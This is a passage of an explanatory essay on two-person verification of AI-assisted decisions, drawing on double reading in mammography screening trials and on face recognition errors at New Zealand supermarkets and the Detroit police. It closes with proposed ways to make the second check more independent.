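That figure is probably too high, because many of the later cancers may not have been visible at screening. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in which experts re-examined the earlier images and could see 20–25% of such cancers. If a quarter were visible in the Dutch images, the second readers found nearly two-thirds of the visible cancers that the first readers missed, and the correlation falls to about 0.2.

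The Dutch programme acts when even one reader suspects cancer, so adding a second reader means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. This is the reverse of double verification, in which one person's doubt is enough to stop an action.

Double reading with arbitration can find more cancers while recalling fewer women. Taylor‐Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of screening at 33 English centres, with 805,206 women. The second reader alone spotted 627 (8.9%) of the 7,055 cancers found. Without these, the detection rate would have been about 8.0 per 1,000 women instead of 8.8. The first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, and double reading with arbitration reduced this figure. Although the second reader flags additional women, the arbitrator rejects many of the suspicions that only one reader had.

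In *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024), Robinson and Johnston report that staff at a screening unit in Northern Ireland discussed 815 women over two years because the two readers disagreed about them. They recalled 312, of whom 40 had cancer, and returned the other 503 to routine screening. The unit needed a third opinion only for the disputed cases, which avoided the waste of getting one for every woman.

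Discussion can also lead readers to drop a correct suspicion. In two studies mentioned in the paper that cites the expert reviews, women cleared by a consensus meeting were more likely to develop cancer before their next screening than women cleared by both readers from the start. The first group had worrying images to begin with, so this difference does not make the meetings useless, but a programme should follow up the cases it dismisses.

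The choice of second reader matters as well. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study of eight radiologists, double reading with consensus raised the share of cancers found from 63.9% to 68.6%. Two breast specialists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only a second reader caught.

### Confirming an answer or forming one

In a primed check, the second nurse has to decide whether her colleague's answer looks right, which she can do without working out the dose herself. The second radiologist has to decide what the images show, so she must examine them to give a considered answer.

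Hiding the first answer helps keep the second judgement separate. Coolen and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, in which Dutch radiologists alternated monthly between seeing and not seeing the first reader's decision. Over 87,487 examinations, the programme found 83% of cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible. False alarms were also more common when it was hidden, affecting 2.6% of women rather than 2.2%. Cymek had found little difference between hidden and visible marks in her laboratory inspections, but her sample was far smaller.

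However, a second person can evidently still add something after seeing a colleague's answer, provided he or she examines the original evidence. Only 12 of the 33 English centres hid the first reader's decision from the second, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. At the others, second readers could look it up, yet across all the centres second readers found hundreds of extra cancers.

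The two procedures also handle disagreement differently. Radiologists expect to disagree on some cases, and the programme has a routine for resolving them, so a second reader who sees something suspicious doesn't have to confront anyone. A nurse who disagrees has to interrupt a colleague who is waiting to give the drug. An organisation that wants its second reviewers to raise disagreements could copy the radiologists: have both people record an answer, and send any mismatches to someone else.

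Separate judgement is probably not the only reason that double reading works better. The Dutch radiologists each read at least 10,000 mammograms a year and did not have to leave a patient to read them. Their success is also easier to measure, because a missed cancer usually comes to light eventually, while a wrong dose may leave no trace. Nobody has tested what would happen if nurses checked drugs under similar conditions. European guidelines recommend double reading of mammograms with consensus or arbitration but do not specify whether the two readings must be independent, so even these rules allow weak checks.

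### When the AI is wrong

Radiologists used computers as an extra check long before modern AI. In *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, Taylor and Potts (2008) found better evidence for increased detection with a second human reader than with the older software. The software also raised the recall rate, whereas arbitration between human readers lowered it.

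Newer systems are much more accurate, which may make their mistakes harder to resist. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had radiologists with different amounts of experience assess mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. According to *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI.

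A senior second reader may therefore reduce the problem without removing it. Jovchevski and colleagues also caution that experience does not always protect people. In one study, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged.

They distinguish two forms of automation bias that need different remedies. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows about that evidence and defers anyway. Requiring each radiologist to examine the images addresses the weak form but does less about the strong form, because a second radiologist who sees the same suggestion may defer for the same reason. Hiding the suggestion until both radiologists have recorded a judgement would address both forms.

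A Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, kept the AI's opinion separate by not showing the radiologists its results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI gave an examination a high enough risk score, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field. This result showed that the combination was not meaningfully worse than two radiologists, but did not clearly show that it was better. Two radiologists with AI as a third reader did better than two radiologists alone.

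### MASAI: letting AI decide who gets two readers

In another Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), AI scored the risk of cancer in each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, as Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

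About 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader, and the rest went to two. Every 100 examinations therefore took about 110 readings instead of the usual 200. That is a 45% reduction, close to the 44.2% reduction in workload that the trial measured.

The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. A lower number suggests that screening missed fewer dangerous tumours.

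| Result | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | No |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% | Yes |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% | No |

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a margin of uncertainty from 35% fewer to 18% more, just within the limit. It also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones (38 compared with 48), but Gommers and colleagues report these figures only descriptively.

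Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The next screening would probably have found some of the extra cancers, and earlier treatment may have helped those women. Others may have been harmless. The higher share of cancers found at screening does not show how many were harmless, because finding more harmless cancers also raises that share.

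Programmes outside Sweden have also found more cancers with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a study of 463,094 women in Germany, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer women were recalled with AI. In a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 13.8% more cancers when they had AI support.

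These results are consistent with those of Dratsch and colleagues. A system that is usually right can improve radiologists' overall results even if its wrong suggestions mislead them badly, much as Skitka's students did better with a fallible aid than without one.

MASAI is strong evidence against requiring two people for every case when a good AI system can pick out the risky ones. But it does not show that one unaided radiologist is as good as two, because the single readers also had the AI's help. The trial also cannot separate the benefit of the AI's marks from the benefit of having two people read the riskiest cases.

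The arrangement is weakest when the AI scores a cancer as low risk, because only one radiologist reads the mammogram and the low score may reassure her. When researchers ran the version of the software used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms, it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found and to 45.0% of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had a single reader. A newer version raised the figure for cancers found at screening to 93.5% but left the figure for interval cancers almost unchanged. A hospital that adopts the rule could send a random sample of low-scoring examinations to a second radiologist who does not see the score, to estimate how many cancers its single readers miss.

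## Where double verification fails

Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket cooperative in New Zealand, required two people to confirm every face recognition match during a trial in 2024, but staff still approached the wrong shoppers. Detroit police have required two examiners and a supervisor to confirm matches since 2019, and they still arrested an innocent woman.

### Two checks in New Zealand supermarkets

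The facial recognition trial ran in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024. Cameras checked everyone who came in against the store's watchlist of people who had behaved violently or caused other serious harm. Two trained staff members verified each alert, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. The system scanned nearly 226 million faces, counting repeat scans, and produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

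During Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial, staff approached a customer after about half of the alerts. An independent evaluator found that they approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of the nine to leave, according to the company's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). That is about one mistake for every 97 approaches. Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* gave a rate of one in 175, based on an earlier count of five mistakes.

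The human checks probably helped a lot. If most of the 534 unconfirmed alerts were wrong matches, staff stopped dozens of errors for each wrong approach that came to light. But the two-person rule applied throughout the trial, so the results don't show how much the second person contributed. Some wrong confirmations may also have gone unnoticed because staff never approached the customer.

It is also unclear how many of the mistakes happened after two people had checked. Sagen's *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* quotes the Commissioner's full report on up to 13 failures, in which staff either approached someone before two people had verified the match or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. The stores need to enforce the rule if staff skipped the second check, and improve the check itself if two people checked and were both wrong.

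In another 31 cases, staff approached the customer but did not record whether the match was right, and in 73 their notes left unclear both whether they approached the customer and whether the match was right. Sagen, a critic of the trial, counts all of these as potential failures. Some may have been good checks that staff wrote up badly, but inspectors would find it hard to enforce a two-person rule when about 6% of the records are this unclear.

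Each store had about 70 alerts in seven months, or one every three days, so the number of alerts does not explain the mistakes. Staff may still have felt rushed, since a customer can leave at any moment, and with so few alerts they got little practice.

One of the nine was Te-Ani Solomon, who was shopping in Rotorua with her 13-year-old son in April 2024. Two employees told her that the store had banned her for shoplifting. They were looking at a phone image of a different Māori woman in a cap, according to Waatea News' *Facial recognition fails tech and ethics tests* (2024). Solomon showed them three forms of identification, but they still asked her to leave. She told RNZ she felt that the technology was "worth more than my word and my ID and photo" (*Woman wrongly kicked out over Foodstuffs facial recognition fail says she'll keep fighting*, 2024). Two employees confronted her, but that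 doesn't establish that both had compared the faces.

Foodstuffs has since tightened its rules. It raised the alert threshold from a 90% likeness at the start of the trial to 93%, according to Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026). Two employees must confirm each match and each new watchlist entry.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act does not require that check on new entries, although it might have helped Byron Long. In April 2025, a B&M store in Cardiff told Long, 66, that he had stolen £75 of goods on an earlier visit. SmarterArticles reports that CCTV confirmed he had paid for the only thing he took, a £7 packet of cat treats. As in Ian Clayton's case, the mistake was in the accusation, not the match. Two people watching the footage before anyone added Long to the list might have noticed it.

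### Detroit's two examiners and a supervisor

Detroit's software compares a photograph of a suspect with a police database and typically returns a list of similar faces, ranked by likeness. An examiner looks for a possible match. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019) directive then requires another examiner and a supervisor to agree, and all three to sign. The FBI trains the examiners, so they are much better prepared than most shop staff.

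According to Lin's *Detroit Police Department agrees to limit facial recognition tech*, Robert Williams's arrest in January 2020 was the first documented wrongful detention based on face recognition in the United States. The arrest came four months after the directive took effect, but police may have run the search before then. The directive also limits searches to serious crimes such as robbery and murder. BridgeDetroit's *10 things Detroiters should know about DPD’s facial recognition policy* notes that this limit would have ruled out the searches for Williams and Oliver, another man who sued. Neither case is therefore a fair test of the two-examiner rule.

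Porcha Woodruff's 2023 arrest is more relevant. She was a suspect in a carjacking, a crime for which the directive allowed a search. If the unit followed its rule, three people had approved the match. The victim then looked at a photo line-up that included the picture of Woodruff the software had found. Woodruff was pregnant. The lead detective knew that witnesses had not described the carjacker as pregnant but did not go back to ask them about it, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*.

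The police chief said the line-up broke department policy and compared it to including "a suspect's twin". The software searches for the face most like the one on camera, so a witness who remembers the culprit well may pick that face too. The same resemblance can lead the software, the examiners and the witness to the same wrong person, so the line-up is a less independent check than it seems.

Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 and agreed to stricter rules, which are attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a match and a line-up. They need further independent evidence, and two commanders must approve the arrest in writing. The line-up may not contain an image that came from face recognition, and the officer who presents it must not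 know which person is the suspect. The court can enforce the agreement for four years.

Independent evidence helps because it can be wrong for different reasons. Woodruff's resemblance to the carjacker does not make a DNA test more likely to implicate her, but it might make an eyewitness more likely to do so. The directive's examples of evidence also include eyewitness testimony.

Detroit's facial recognition searches fell from 102 in 2023 to 27 in 2024, and possible matches fell from 40 to 15, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025). Fewer matches put fewer people at risk of wrongful arrest. But the figures do not measure how many matches were right, and the stricter rules applied for only part of 2024.

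*With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) criticizes officers in Florida for using possible facial recognition matches as grounds for arrest when they should have investigated further.

### How the second check loses its value

Double verification fails most simply when the second person knows the first one's answer. In Detroit, the second examiner reviews the candidate the first has chosen, according to a presentation by the Detroit Police Department (2024). The match form has spaces for the proposed face and all three names. The settlement protects witnesses from hints by keeping the suspect's identity from the officer who runs the line-up, but it gives the second examiner no similar protection. Foodstuffs requires two people to verify each match but does not specify that they must do so separately.

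Even if neither reviewer knows the other's answer, both may see only the match that the AI proposed. Detroit's forms carry a warning that any result is false if the culprit's photograph is not in the database. If one stranger in 100,000 looks enough like the culprit to fool a trained examiner, a database of a million people would contain about ten such strangers. The software is good at finding them, so examiners who rarely confuse two randomly chosen faces can still make many mistakes with the faces the software selects.

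A junior reviewer may also defer to a senior one, as some nurses do. It is unclear from these face recognition cases whether that happened. Detroit's order of review offers some protection, because the supervisor looks at the match after both examiners have judged it. A shop could do the same by having the trainee answer before the manager. Detroit's supervisor may still approve the match without looking closely, since two trained people have already agreed.

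Under time pressure, people can confirm a match without properly checking it. The risk is greater in a system with hundreds of alerts a day than in Detroit, which ran about two searches a month in 2024. These failures are also hard to detect afterwards. Foodstuffs keeps information about each alert for three years but deletes the face image from the system at midnight. This protects customers' privacy, but an auditor reviewing the alert a month later can see who confirmed it but cannot repeat the comparison unless the store still has the CCTV footage.

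Double verification can also fail when two reviewers correctly confirm a match but someone else acts on it badly. Foodstuffs lets stores use contracted security guards to respond to confirmed alerts, so the guard who approaches the customer may not have compared the faces. The guard could approach the wrong customer, as staff at Sainsbury's did with Warren Rajah. One remedy is to require whoever approaches the customer to compare the faces again.

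Staff also need to be able to change their minds. Solomon produced new evidence, but a rule that ends with two confirmations doesn't cover what a guard should do with it. Identification will not always settle the matter, because a Foodstuffs watchlist entry includes a name only if the store has one. A guard could still respond to a customer's protest by calling someone who was not involved in the first decision.

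Finally, reviewers cannot correct the system when it misses someone. Raising the threshold from 90% to 93% should reduce false alerts, but it will make the system miss more people on the watchlist. Foodstuffs cannot easily count these misses, because it deletes images of unmatched customers within 60 seconds. It could estimate the number by adding volunteers' photographs to a test watchlist and having the volunteers walk through the doors.

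### Who answers when two people signed

Either reviewer could have prevented a wrongful ejection by saying no, so in principle having a partner makes neither of them less responsible for it. But afterward, each can point out that the other could have stopped it.

Sharing the task can nevertheless make each reviewer less worried about blame. Suppose a guard working alone would take all the blame for a wrongful ejection. If she gets a partner who independently catches 60% of wrong matches, her care makes a difference only in the other 40%. If they also split the blame equally, catching a wrong match spares her, on average, a fifth as much blame as before (0.40 × 0.50), or a twentieth if her partner catches 90%.

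An employer can avoid this by judging each guard on her own answers, including wrong approvals that her partner caught. Her incentive to check then no longer depends on how good her partner is.

The law mostly holds the organisation responsible rather than the two reviewers. The EU AI Act places its duties on the provider and the deployer, so they pay its fines, not the employees who signed. The Act gives an injured customer no right to damages, so he would have to rely on other law, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people claim compensation from the organisation responsible for misusing their data.

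In English law, an employer is generally liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work. If two people are liable for the same damage, the victim can usually recover the full amount from either. A court can then divide the cost between them according to their responsibility, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. A second signature therefore does not halve what the customer can claim. If a security company supplies the guards, it and the store may disagree about which of them is liable.

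Lawsuits over face recognition have not established how to divide responsibility between reviewers. Williams sued the city of Detroit, its police chief and a detective, but no examiner. The parties settled without admission of liability, so the court never had to decide who was at fault.

In New Zealand, the dispute has been about which organisation should be accountable. Solomon took Foodstuffs to the Human Rights Review Tribunal. She told RNZ that the company argued there that it was the wrong target because the store had its own owner. She replied that the owners probably had little choice about joining the trial of the technology. Foodstuffs now states that it and the stores take "100% ownership, accountability and responsibility" for using the technology lawfully. That commitment would be more useful to customers if it named someone they could complain to.

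Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that when several people share oversight of an AI system, the organisation must explicitly assign each of them tasks and responsibilities. For double verification, that means deciding in advance who compares the faces, who decides whether to approach the customer and who answers his complaint.

### Repairs and their evidence

Organisations can strengthen double verification in several ways, but much of the evidence comes from work without AI.

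| Repair | Closest evidence | Did it involve AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI output | In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results, and one radiologist plus AI did no worse than two radiologists | Yes, but the trial did not test showing them the results |
| Hide the first reviewer's answer | A Dutch breast screening programme found more cancers when second readers could not see the first decision | No |
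| Judge each reviewer separately | In Cymek's experiments, pairs who expected individual feedback found more failures than people working alone | No, a simulated automated system |
| Plant known errors | Airport software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice | No |
| Record disagreements | Breast screening programmes send disputed cases to a third radiologist or a meeting | No |
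| Name an owner for the quality of the checks | Banks have independent validators and an accountable manager for their models | Partly, since regulators apply the same principles to AI models |

Judging first is difficult when the alert is the only reason to look at a customer. But the reviewer doesn't have to know which comparison triggered the alert. The software could show her four pairs of faces, only one of which the system had matched, and she would mark any that showed the same person. This borrows from the police line-up and would take roughly four times as long. If she approved pairs that the system had rejected, the shop would also learn that she was approving matches too readily.

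Detroit could do something similar more easily, because its software already returns a list of faces. The second examiner could receive the list in random order, without the likeness scores or the first examiner's choice, and pick one face or none. If both examiners separately chose the same face, their agreement would be stronger evidence than a second signature is now. It still would not prove that the face belonged to the culprit, since both might choose the same lookalike.

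An employer can plant known errors to judge whether a second reviewer is worthwhile. Suppose a supermarket chain sends 50 false matches to pairs of guards, and the first and second guards each approve 20. If their errors were unrelated, both guards would approve about eight of the same matches. If both approve 14, the error correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and the second guard catches only 30% of the false matches that the first approves.

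A store that gets one alert every three days could not include 50 planted errors without swamping the real alerts. Twenty-five stores could include two each, but the results would then describe the whole chain and not any particular guard. The software must also cancel each planted alert as soon as both guards have answered, so that nobody approaches a customer because of it.

Planted errors might improve checking as well as measure it, because people seem to notice a higher share of false matches when false matches are more common. But guards who know that many alerts are tests may take a real one less seriously.

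Recording disagreements takes much less work. Detroit's weekly reports to its civilian oversight board must include how many searches did and did not produce a lead, but they need not separately count those in which the second examiner rejected the first one's choice. That number would help show whether the second examiner was really checking. If a careful second examiner would reject 4% of the matches she receives, the chance that she rejects none in 100 is only about 2%. A long run without disagreement therefore suggests that she is copying her colleague, unless the first examiner almost never makes mistakes.

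Someone with the power to act on these figures has to look at them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between people who correct individual outputs and people who look for patterns over time and can change the system or the way others use it. The second job suits one named owner. The owner would answer for how well the reviewers approve individual matches, but would not approve them herself. She could cut the reviewers' workload, retrain them or switch the system off.

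Detroit already makes one officer responsible for randomly evaluating whether users follow the rules. An owner responsible for the quality of the checks would also need to find out whether reviewers who follow the rules are catching errors. Someone else should choose the errors planted to test reviewers, because the owner answers for the results and so has a reason to make the test easy.
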